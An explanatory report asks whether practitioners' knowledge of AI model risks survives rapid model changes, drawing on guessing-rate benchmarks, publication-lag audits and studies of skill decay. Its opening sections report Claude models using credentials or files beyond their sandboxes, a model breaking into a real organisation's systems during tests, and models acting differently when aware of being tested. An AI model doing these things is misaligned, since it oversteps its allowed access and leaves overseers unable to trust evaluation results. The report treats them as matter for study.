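# Can practitioners' knowledge of AI risks keep up with changing AI models?

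## What staff need to know about AI models and how that knowledge fails

Banks, hospitals, software firms and public offices now give a good deal of their work to AI models. Most of these are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, code or actions on request. The models make mistakes, some of which are hard to see, so organisations rely on people to decide which tasks a model may do, check what it produces and step in when something goes wrong. Those people need to know how the model behaves, and they learn this from a course, a colleague or their own experience. They can forget what they learned, and what they remember can stop being true because developers replace their models every few months. Whether training can solve both problems is an open question, and much of the evidence on it comes from fields older than language models.

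### A rule that does not carry over

Consider a rule that a course might well teach: this assistant guesses when it does not know the answer. One benchmark measures how far that holds for each leading model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions from law, health, business, software engineering and other fields, and a model may decline to answer any of them. From the replies the testing firm computes what it calls a hallucination rate, which in plainer words is a guessing rate:

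guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula for the guessing rate leaves out correct answers. Suppose two models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right. If the first has a guessing rate of 4%, it gives wrong answers to 16 of the other 400 and a partial answer or none to the rest. If the second has a rate of 59%, it gives 236 wrong answers. Both models get the same number of questions right, but the second is far more dangerous to a reader who does not check its answers.

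In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Staff who learned from that model that the assistant invents answers when it does not know them were right. For its successor the rate dropped by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, which brings it to about 50%. By the autumn of 2026 Artificial Analysis listed 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so anyone still relying on the lesson of 2025 would be looking for invented answers that had become rare. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis found a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. If an employer switched to that model, staff who had learned from Gemini 4 Argon that the assistant leaves blank what it does not know would mistake many invented answers for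 facts.

The comparison across years is rough because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it revised the benchmark in October 2026. It warns that this alone lowered most models' overall scores. The change should affect the guessing rate less, because questions that nearly every model answers correctly barely count toward it. In any case, a fall from 88% to 4% is too large to be explained by a change of questions.

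Figures on a different risk have changed just as fast. Developers test their models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and count how often a model reaches outside it. Anthropic ran such a test in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures come from controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). An instructor who quoted the older figure in December would have overstated the newer model's rate by a factor of more than twelve.

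A new version of a model is not necessarily safer than the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1's results on the standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. It also raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. An incident, as well as a new version, can therefore change what people know about a model's risks.

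### Who has to know what

From here on, "practitioner" means anyone whose job includes judging an AI system's output or risks. Safety-relevant knowledge is what that person must know to foresee, notice and respond to the system's errors or harmful behaviour. This knowledge differs a great deal from job to job.

A tester at an AI laboratory, who tries to find out what a model can and will do before customers get it, must know whether her test environment is really closed. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its test records and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The tester must also know whether the model treats the situation as a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts,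 and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested contributed to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how far, or in which direction, the awareness alters behaviour. Without that information, a tester cannot assume that Mythos 5.2's low sandbox escape rate of 3.1% would hold outside a test, because the model also had the highest rate of test awareness of the four.

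Outside testers also have trouble knowing what their own verdicts are based on. The evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It reached that view by September 23, using an early snapshot of the model, API access and some information from Anthropic. When it published on November 9, it pointed readers to its newer assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

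A bank's model-risk officer decides whether the bank may use a model, for example to read loan files, and under what limits. The officer runs few tests and mostly works from other people's results, so he or she needs to know what a published figure measures, which version and setting it belongs to, and whether the supplier has changed anything since. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that shortly after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised some of the scores it had published for the model and went on changing others. An approval file that quoted the launch-day scores could therefore be out of date even if the model itself had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page already marks the model as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

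A doctor who uses an assistant to summarise records or look up a drug interaction needs less theory. He needs to know what kinds of errors the assistant makes, how to spot one in the few minutes he has, and when not to use it. If he also does research, he may need to know which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic then serves an answer from an older model, Opus 5. What he has learned about Fable's errors does not apply to that answer. The filters also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, so Fable may now answer a question that used to go to the older model.

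### Durable and perishable knowledge

Some of what these three people need to know is durable, meaning that it holds from one model to the next. "Open the source before you rely on the citation" was good advice in 2023 and still is. Knowledge that applies to only one model or version is perishable. Examples are Gemini 4 Argon's 4% and the list of requests that Fable blocks.

The model that knows most need not be the one that most readily declines to answer, and this lesson from the guessing figures may remain true as models change. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the field of 40 models despite its 88% guessing rate, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its high score mainly to its accuracy. A year and several generations later, GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis' general index of model intelligence and had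 a guessing rate of 59%. Conversely, in an Artificial Analysis ranking from the weeks when GPT-6 Astra led the overall score, the lowest guessing rate of all, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Since factual recall rises with model size, that model probably guesses so rarely because it leaves most questions unanswered.

Weak judgement about research may also persist from one model to the next. In one exercise before the release of Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to work on hard biological problems. The system card, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the model, "like previous models", showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A scientist who learned to watch for this in an earlier Claude model could still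 apply the lesson to Mythos 5.2.

Durable knowledge has two weaknesses, though. The first is that it is general. A practitioner who knows that assistants sometimes invent things still needs to know how often the current model does this, which is perishable knowledge, to decide sensibly whether to check every answer or one in twenty. The second is that it may stop being true. Nobody can tell from past models alone whether a pattern will hold in the next one, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own analysis that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Separating the two kinds of knowledge is still useful, because durable knowledge is worth teaching in a course and perishable knowledge often is not. A dated page that someone keeps current may work better for perishable knowledge.

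### Three failures

Suppose a bank analyst passes on a figure that an AI assistant made up. The incident log records one error, but that error could have happened in three different ways.

Staff may forget what they have learned. For example, an employee learns on a course to check figures against the source document, then works on something else for eight months and loses the habit. Forgetting, or skill decay, is the loss of learned knowledge or skill during a period without use. The remedy is practice, repeated at intervals that studies of forgetting can help to set.

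Or she may remember everything. The course taught her that the assistant declines when it is unsure, which was true until the bank changed models last month. She recalls the rule correctly, but it is now obsolete. Practice won't help and may do harm by making her surer of a false rule. She needs to learn the new fact when the model changes, not at an annual refresher. An exam may not reveal the problem either, because she will get full marks if the answer key was written for the old model. Audits of the published literature have tried to measure how fast findings about AI go out of date.

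The remaining possibility is that she knew what to do and her knowledge was still correct, but she did not act on it because she had forty files to finish by five o'clock and the figure looked plausible. More teaching would not help. More time might, as might a form that will not close until she has entered the page number of the source, or a monthly report on how often she checks compared with her colleagues. Experiments have studied one form of this failure, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong recommendation that they would otherwise have rejected.

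An organisation can tell these failures apart with modest effort by asking the analyst what the rule is, comparing her answer with how the current model behaves, and looking at a sample of her work. If she cannot state the rule, or gives a version that was never correct, she has probably forgotten it. If she gives a rule that was correct last month but no longer is, her knowledge is obsolete. If she states the current rule but her files show no checks, she is not applying what she knows. Many organisations skip the comparison and order everyone to repeat the course, which addresses only forgetting.

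### How researchers measure whether training works

The strongest evidence usually comes from a randomised trial. Researchers assign training by chance, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and any later difference too large to be luck must come from the training. They often assign whole hospitals or teams rather than individuals, because trained staff may pass on what they learn to colleagues. When random assignment is not possible, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that sorts people almost as arbitrarily. For example, a licensing board might require a new examination only of people who qualified after a certain date. The groups may still differ in other ways, such as age, since people who qualified later are also younger, and researchers have to show that this does not explain the result.

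For behaviour that a person either shows or does not, the natural measure is the risk difference, the gap between the groups in percentage points. Say 120 of 200 trained staff check their sources, and 100 of 200 untrained staff do. That is 60% against 50%, a risk difference of 10 points. (An advertisement for the course might call the same result a 20% improvement, since 60 is a fifth more than 50.)

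With only 400 people, luck could account for much of those 10 points, and the confidence interval shows how much. It is a range around the estimate, and researchers compute it by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would catch the true value 95% of the time. In the example:

95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × √(60 × 40 ÷ 200 + 50 × 50 ÷ 200) ≈ 10 ± 9.7 points

The interval runs from 0.3 to 19.7, so the data are about as consistent with the course having almost no effect as with it having a large one. With 50 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −9 to 29, too wide to show whether the course helps or harms.

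Test scores need a different measure because studies use different scales, such as marks out of 20 or out of 100. Researchers divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread. The result is a standardised effect size. If trained staff average 72, untrained staff average 66, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average trained person does better than about 66% of the untrained. Effect sizes have no units, so readers can compare studies, but they can also easily forget what the studies measured.

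What the studies measured matters more than the arithmetic. A study of training can ask participants whether they liked it, test what they know afterwards, observe what they do at work, or count the resulting effects on patients, customers or systems. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because people can enjoy a course and learn nothing from it. A test can detect forgotten knowledge and, if its answer key is up to date, obsolete knowledge too. But the analyst with forty files would pass the test, and only observing her at work would reveal her failure. Outcomes matter most in the end, but serious harm is rare and has many causes, so a study needs a very large sample to detect a change in it.

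### Why the evidence comes mostly from medicine

Doctors had to keep learning throughout their careers long before anyone worked with language models, and licensing bodies in many countries require it, so there is a great deal of training to study. Hospitals and insurers also record prescriptions, tests and deaths for their own purposes, so researchers can see what doctors did after a course without asking them. Few employers keep comparable records of how their staff use AI assistants.

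These results may not carry over fully to AI, because medical guidance changes more slowly. A blood pressure recommendation typically stands for years, so a doctor who learned it last spring can assume it still applies. By contrast, Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later, on November 9. A medical trial that follows participants for a year mostly measures whether they forget what they learned or fail to act on it, because little of that knowledge goes out of date during the trial. Its results are therefore a fair guide to how well staff will keep a lasting habit, but probably too optimistic a guide to how well they will retain knowledge that soon goes out of date.

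Correct practice is also usually better defined in medicine. A guideline states which patients should get which drug, and an auditor can count from the records how often it was followed. For the use of AI, correct practice often depends on the model. Checking every answer may be a waste of a doctor's time if the model's guessing rate is 4%, and the least she should do if it is 59%. If cheema is right, even the developer of a model that recognises tests has published no usable answer on how far testers should discount its good results. A trial can show that a course raised the share of staff who follow a practice, but someone must first have established that the practice is right for the model they now use.

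## Publication audits of how quickly findings about AI models become outdated

People who write courses on AI risks take many of their facts from published studies, and a study can describe only the models its authors had at the time of testing. If those models are old by the time the study appears, staff may learn facts that are already obsolete when the course teaches them. In 2026, several researchers measured how old the models in published studies are.

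Most of these audits measured some form of evaluation lag, the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) gives the dates for a typical case, a comparison of three models on Persian surgical board examinations. OpenAI released GPT-5, the newest of the three, on 7 August 2025. The researchers ran all their tests that September, and *Scientific Reports* published the paper on 8 May 2026.

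evaluation lag = 8 May 2026 − 7 August 2025 = 274 days

By May, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The 274-day figure is also the lowest available, because it ignores older models in the same paper, such as GPT-4o, which was then almost two years old. Course writers add further delay, so someone who took a fact about GPT-5 from this paper in early December 2026 would be teaching about a model released 16 months earlier.

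### How old the tested models are

Iacono collected 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, on subjects from diagnosis to software repair. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication. A quarter of the studies had a newest model no more than about 75 days old, and another quarter had one at least 478 days old. The extremes were 11 and 939 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

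Recently posted papers can still test old models. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old. In another study, students used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which was 758 days old. The researchers used GPT-5 to polish their English but did not repeat the test with it. Only three of the 40 studies clearly reran some of their tests on a successor model, although 35 included a model family that already had one. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety and coded them alone, with help from GPT-5.6, so the medians describe only these 40 papers, not the whole literature.

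Audits with larger samples find that the models studied are older. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records on language models in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Among the 5,775 records that named a datable model in the title or abstract, the mean lag between the model's release and the paper's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

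Part of that rise was inevitable, because a model that gets no further releases grows three months older every quarter. The audit estimated that the mean lag would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023. Their move to newer models offset about 56% of the drift (95% interval 50% to 65%). They would have had to switch nearly twice as fast to keep the lag constant.

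Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, looked beyond medicine at 1,845 publications that compared or tested general-purpose models, the latest from 28 November 2026. The median model was 474 days old. By year of publication, the medians were 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. The drop in 2026 is weak evidence of improvement because the samples differ: nearly all the papers from 2023 and 2024 came from existing reviews, and nearly all those from 2026 came from her own searches. In addition, the quarter of papers with the oldest models had models at least 819 days old in 2025 and at least 1,048 days old in 2026.

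Her count of successors is more informative than the models' ages, because a model of a given age now has more successors, and more recent ones. Of the 2026 papers whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release, compared with 69% in 2023.

### Slow journals and old choices

Peer review explains only part of the delay. Gabashvili examined 545 journal articles with a recorded submission date. The median model was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the journal then took a median of 137 days to publish. Among articles published after a successor model's release, 81% had also been submitted after that release, so most of them would have been behind the current model even if peer review were instant.

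Some of the time before submission goes to running the study, writing it up and perhaps being rejected by other journals, but some of it reflects which model the researchers chose. In a sample studied by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, and the median preprint tested one released three months earlier. The difference arose because 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families that were still getting new releases, trials used models no older than those in other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the cause is the choice of model and that trial designers could fix it, for instance by planning from the start to swap in a newer one.

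The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and took two years to report would count as a study of a discontinued family because it was slow. Excluding such trials removes much of the delay the comparison was meant to detect and leaves only 22 trials. The researchers also treat GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT as one family, although ChatGPT has since run on newer models. Half of the trials did not specify a version, so some of them probably tested a newer model and had a shorter lag than calculated. Planning for a replacement model is still good advice, whichever cause matters more.

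### Distance from the best available model

Evaluation lag does not account for differences in capability. A small, cheap model released last week has almost no lag, even if it is far weaker than the model a hospital or bank would buy. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the difference in capability instead. They preregistered their analysis plan and found 112,303 candidate records from January 2022 to April 2026 in an open index of scholarly work. A language model sorted the candidates, and 18,574 qualified as tests of a named model on an applied task. Two human coders checked a sample of the language model's decisions.

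The yardstick was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper they calculated:

capability gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model tested

They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best models gained roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap was also growing by about 4 points a year.

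The estimated size of the gap depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse stated this. For most of the others, the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap would have been 14.84 points if they had assumed no delay, and 3.83 points if they had assumed a full year. It was 3.52 points in the 746 usable papers that gave a date, but that is probably too low for the rest, because authors who record their test dates may also choose models more carefully. It is well established that the typical paper tests a model weaker than the best one available, but the headline figure of ten months is uncertain.

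An earlier version of the audit estimated that peer-review delay would explain about a quarter of the gap, and readers could easily take the other three quarters as avoidable. The revised version drops this estimate because outside figures on publication delay cannot show how much of the gap the delay caused. The revision is right, because the gap compares models on the day of the test. Time spent in review afterwards cannot create the gap and affects the calculation only through the assumed test date. The remainder would not all be avoidable either, because a leading model with its reasoning turned up can cost 10 to 100 times as much to test as a cheaper one from the same company.

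The wording of papers' results may be a bigger problem for course writers than the papers' age. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general from tests of particular models, and the odds of such wording rose by 23% with each year of publication. Many recent models can also reason at length before they answer, which often changes the result. Of 524 full papers on such models, 21% stated whether this mode was on. A course writer who reads that "AI" fails at some clinical task may be unable to find out which model failed, or with what settings. The researchers also tested whether papers with negative findings had used weaker models than other papers, and found no clear difference.

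### Models that are no longer available

Vendors sometimes withdraw the model used in a study. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) looked up the actual or planned retirement dates of the 50 models named most often in PubMed abstracts. These models were mentioned 8,931 times in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the vendor had retired the model before the paper was published or was due to retire it within two years afterwards.

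Only 2.9% of all mentions were of models that had already been retired when the paper was published, but the share is much higher for some models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and a third of the 172 papers that used it were published after its retirement. GPT-5, the newest model in the surgical examination study, has a retirement date of 11 December 2026. A course based on that paper and first taught in January 2027 would describe a model that its developer no longer offers.

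Retirement also makes a finding harder to check. While both versions are running, an employer can give the old and new models the same questions and see whether the finding still holds. After the old model is retired, only its published scores remain. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but they made up only 12% of the mentions.

Researchers seem to drop models sooner than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models across 108,514 papers that cited them up to the end of 2025, counting only papers that used the model as a research tool. Use typically rises, peaks and declines. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak, and finds that lifespan shrinks by 23% with each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another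 has less than half the lifespan.

The evidence is weakest for the newest models. The counts are yearly, so a model released in 2023 has at most three data points, and the study fits a parabola, which can pass exactly through any three points. The study also measures how long scientists keep using a model, not how long a finding about it stays true. A bank with a long contract may use a model for years after researchers have stopped, and the old findings would still be relevant to its staff.

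### How findings age in medicine

Medicine has a longer record of measuring this. Its best summaries of evidence are systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and combine their results. Shojania and colleagues (2007) recorded how long such reviews lasted before there were signs that they needed updating. According to *PROTOCOL: Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*, 7% of the reviews already showed such signs when they were published. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a figure suggesting that reviews may stay current for a median of just under three years where research moves quickly.

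Medical reviews are published no faster than studies of AI. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of 8.0 months between the last search for evidence and publication. The surgical examination study also took about eight months from its tests to publication.

The 7% and Gabashvili's 97% measure different things, so they don't show that AI findings become outdated many times faster than medical reviews. Shojania and colleagues looked for new evidence that bore on a review's conclusions, whereas Gabashvili looked for a newer model, which may or may not behave differently. Even in medicine, an old review is usually still correct. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that when reviewers update the reviews published by Cochrane, a large international network, the results and conclusions change in only 3%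 to 9% of cases.

None of the audits offers a comparable figure for AI. To get one, researchers would have to repeat a large sample of old experiments on current models and count how many conclusions changed, which Gringras and Salahshoor explicitly leave to others. One argument for expecting more than 9% is that a new drug trial adds evidence about the same drug, while a new model is a different object with its own strengths and errors. Iacono's median of 281 days is the age of a model at publication, not the time a finding takes to become false, so it is not a reason to retrain staff every 281 days. Iacono calls the half-lives in his title a metaphor.

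### Which findings need refreshing

Some findings clearly become outdated. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks on a test of repairing real software faults, and that GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The test conditions differed somewhat, as Iacono warns, but programmers taught that the assistant fails two times in three would have been far off once GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

Other cases are less clear. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) presents an Oxford study as an example of research that is already out of date when it is published. In the study, AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and by February 2026 ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2. The error rate may well be outdated. The explanation could still hold, because a new model doesn't make people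 better at describing their symptoms, but it could fail if newer models are better at asking for what users leave out.

Iacono therefore proposes judging each claim separately, whereas most readers judge a whole paper by its date. He distinguishes four kinds of claim. Claims about current capability, such as scores, rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do, are likely to become outdated after any major release. Claims about a deployed system, including what it refuses and how fast it answers, can become outdated whenever the supplier changes the product, even if the model stays the same. The third kind concerns error patterns, which may persist while scores improve. The fourth concerns effects on people and institutions, which usually change more slowly, though they still depend partly on the model.

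The table applies this scheme to five statements that a course might contain.

| Training statement | Kind of claim | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| "When this assistant does not get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 4% of the time and otherwise mostly leaves a blank." | Current capability | At every change of model or settings |
| "The assistant passes most biology research requests to an older model." | Deployed system | When the supplier changes its filters or routing, even under the same product name |
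| "The model overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work." | Error pattern | At every new model, with a few cases that the old one got wrong |
| "People often get wrong health advice from a chatbot because of how they ask." | Effect on people | When the product starts to question users differently, and otherwise at a fixed review date |
| "Open the source before you rely on a citation." | Rule based on an error pattern | If tests show that false or irrelevant citations have become very rare |

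The last statement fits the scheme least well, because it is an instruction and Iacono sorts findings. It can still be classified by the finding it rests on, which is that models sometimes cite sources that do not exist or do not support the point. The instruction is durable because it still applies when the rate of these errors changes a lot. A lawyer should open the source whether a model misuses one citation in five or one in fifty.

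Course writers can easily adapt Iacono's advice to researchers. He asks authors to record the exact model, settings and test dates, to note any newer releases when a journal accepts the paper, and to state what would trigger a new test. For important claims that are likely to change, he suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance and running them on the model's successor. A hospital could keep thirty questions, mostly ones that the old assistant got wrong or only just got right. If the new assistant makes the same mistakes, the hospital can keep the lesson and update its date. Otherwise, someone has to rewrite the lesson before the next class.

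Nobody has yet tested how well this works. Iacono has not shown that two people would sort the same claims in the same way, or that a small set of cases predicts the result of a full rerun. Thirty questions would also miss most rare errors. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 200 answers, there is an 86% chance that none of the thirty answers will contain any, so passing this check is not enough reason to drop a lesson about that kind of error.

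## Studies of forgetting, and how often training would need repeating

An employer can keep the lessons in its course accurate by rerunning its test cases on every new assistant, but staff still have to remember them. Psychologists began measuring how people forget skills in the early 1900s, often by experimenting on themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes a researcher who learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early experiments usually lost part of the skill but relearned it faster than they had first learned it. A refresher can therefore probably be much shorter than the original course, though it is harder to say how soon staff would need one.

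### How fast people forget

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known synthesis in 1998. They pooled 189 results from 53 articles, each comparing performance at the end of training with performance after a period without use. According to Tatel's dissertation, people tested within a day had lost almost nothing, while those tested after a year or more had lost 1.4 standard deviations. A loss of that size would put the average trainee below about 92% of newly trained people. The estimate for a year or more is uncertain, because it comes from only three results and a table in the same dissertation gives it as 1.27.

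The losses at shorter intervals do not form a smooth curve either. They were 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.03 after six to twelve months. The figures differ because each comes from different studies, with tasks ranging from typing to memorising nonsense syllables, so the smaller loss at one to three months does not mean that people recovered their skills.

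In the 1998 synthesis, mental tasks showed a loss of 1.15, against 0.75 for physical ones, and accuracy declined much more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). Checking an AI assistant's output is mental work in which accuracy matters, so it falls in the category with the larger loss in both comparisons.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, is a much larger synthesis, drawing on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimates the loss per month, whereas the older work sorted studies into broad time bands. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their accuracy gain from training after about 6.5 months without using the skill, and half of their speed gain after about 13.

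The 6.5-month figure is the closest the field has to a half-life for training, but it describes skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube. In the dissertation that preceded the article, Tatel excludes multiple-choice tests and reciting steps because neither involves a physical action. The same rule would exclude a test of what staff know about an AI model. Applying the figure to judgement is therefore an extrapolation, and the older comparison of mental and physical tasks suggests that 6.5 months may be too long an estimate.

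There is also little data on long breaks, which employers most need to know about. In Tatel's version, 44% of the 493 intervals between training and test were shorter than a week, and just 29 were longer than six months. The length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation between results on accuracy. In 378 of 1,352 results, people performed better after the break than before it. Most of these came from breaks of a week or less, and Tatel suspects that the final test often gave people a chance to practise, which would mean that the true losses are larger than the published ones.

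Findings on workplace training are even less consistent. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combines 111 results from 35 manuscripts and finds an overall loss of 0.38 standard deviations. For breaks longer than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relation to the length of the break. Length still predicted loss in a regression that took other factors into account, but these results don't show when training should be repeated, and none came from a break of more than 180 days. Losses were greatest in tasks with moderate mental demands and hardly any physical ones, a description that also fits reviewing documents at a desk.

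People may hold on to complex work better than this suggests. Arthur, Naber and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (2024) that most research on skill decay has used simple material such as word lists. They trained 81 students for five hours on a simulated oil-rig rescue and called them back after 73 days on average. Teams lost the most when they went straight back to working together, and less when each member first ran the whole operation alone. In an earlier experiment of the same type, individuals had lost only 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks. However, a complex task takes longer to test, and people can refresh their memory during the test, which a doctor who meets a dangerous error in an AI summary has no chance to do beforehand.

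### First aid and resuscitation

The best field evidence on how training wears off comes from resuscitation. Hospitals train large numbers of staff to give chest compressions and breaths to a person whose heart has stopped, the certificates have fixed renewal dates, and a manikin with sensors records how well each person performs. Resuscitation also resembles the supervision of AI in that most staff rarely need the skill but need it immediately when they do.

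*Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* (AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 265 nurses at a cancer centre in Jordan, all of whom passed a practical test directly after their course. The researchers retested each nurse once, after one, three or six months. Among critical care nurses, 83% needed remedial training after one month, 73% after three and 83% after six. On general wards, the figures were 74%, 92% and 91%. American guidelines at the time recommended renewing the certificate every two years.

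These failure rates overstate the danger to patients, because a nurse who missed any criterion failed the whole test. Most of the failures had already appeared at one month, and the failure rate was little or no higher at six months. Different nurses were tested at each interval, so the results cannot show how any one nurse's skills changed, but the pattern does not look like a gradual decline over two years.

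Doctors in another study kept their skills for longer. Gugelmin-Almeida, Tobase and colleagues (2022), in *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, review 21 studies of retraining in resuscitating children. In one of them, Braun and colleagues had 42 trainee doctors repeat a scenario until each had mastered it, which took one to two hours. After two months 92% still performed at that level, after four months 71%, and after six months 56%. Practising to mastery may have helped the doctors retain their skills better than the nurses, who took an ordinary course, but the two studies used different tests and standards.

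Evidence from ordinary workplaces is less clear. In *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace*, Anderson, Gaetz and Masse (2011) tested 257 employees near Vancouver, all paid to give first aid at work, on a manikin representing a person choking in a wheelchair. They conclude that many skills deteriorate within 90 days, long before the two-year renewal. Their table only partly supports this. Of those trained in the past month, 62% opened the airway correctly. The share stayed between 53% and 72% among people trained up to 18 months earlier, and was 36% or lower among those trained before that. Only 14% of the most recently trained group performed abdominal thrusts correctly, compared with 80% of people trained three to six months earlier, a difference that forgetting cannot explain. The groups were small, with 21 people in the most recently trained one, and the quality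 of their instructors may have differed.

In the same study, fewer than 5% of participants made sure that they were in no danger themselves before they started. People trained within the past month did so about as rarely as people trained more than three years before, so the failure had little to do with forgetting, and repeating the course would hardly help with it. Scores on the written exam held up better than practical skills, so an employer that relied on the exam would have thought its first-aiders better prepared than they were.

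### Short practice against long courses

If skills fade within months, an obvious answer is to replace the long course every year or two with brief, frequent practice. Lin and colleagues tested this with 87 people who care for sick children, in a trial that Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues summarise. One group practised on a manikin at least once a month, with live feedback on the depth and speed of their compressions. The other took the usual course. A year later about 72% of the first group and 20% of the second gave excellent compressions. (Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, describe a narrower benefit from the same trial, confined to compression depth on the child manikin.)

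The monthly group practised more often and had feedback, so we can't tell from the trial how much the spacing itself contributed. Patocka and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of spacing by giving 49 ambulance staff the same 14 hours of training, either in two full days or in four weekly sessions. Three months later both groups had the same average skill score, 2.5, although the spaced group had kept its theoretical knowledge. Lin's group therefore probably benefited from continuing to practise rather than from the spacing itself.

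Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retained more when training was spread out. In one trial, nursing students whose training was spaced still compressed the chest to a better depth than the comparison group three months later. But the studies were too different to combine into one estimate, and several had design weaknesses.

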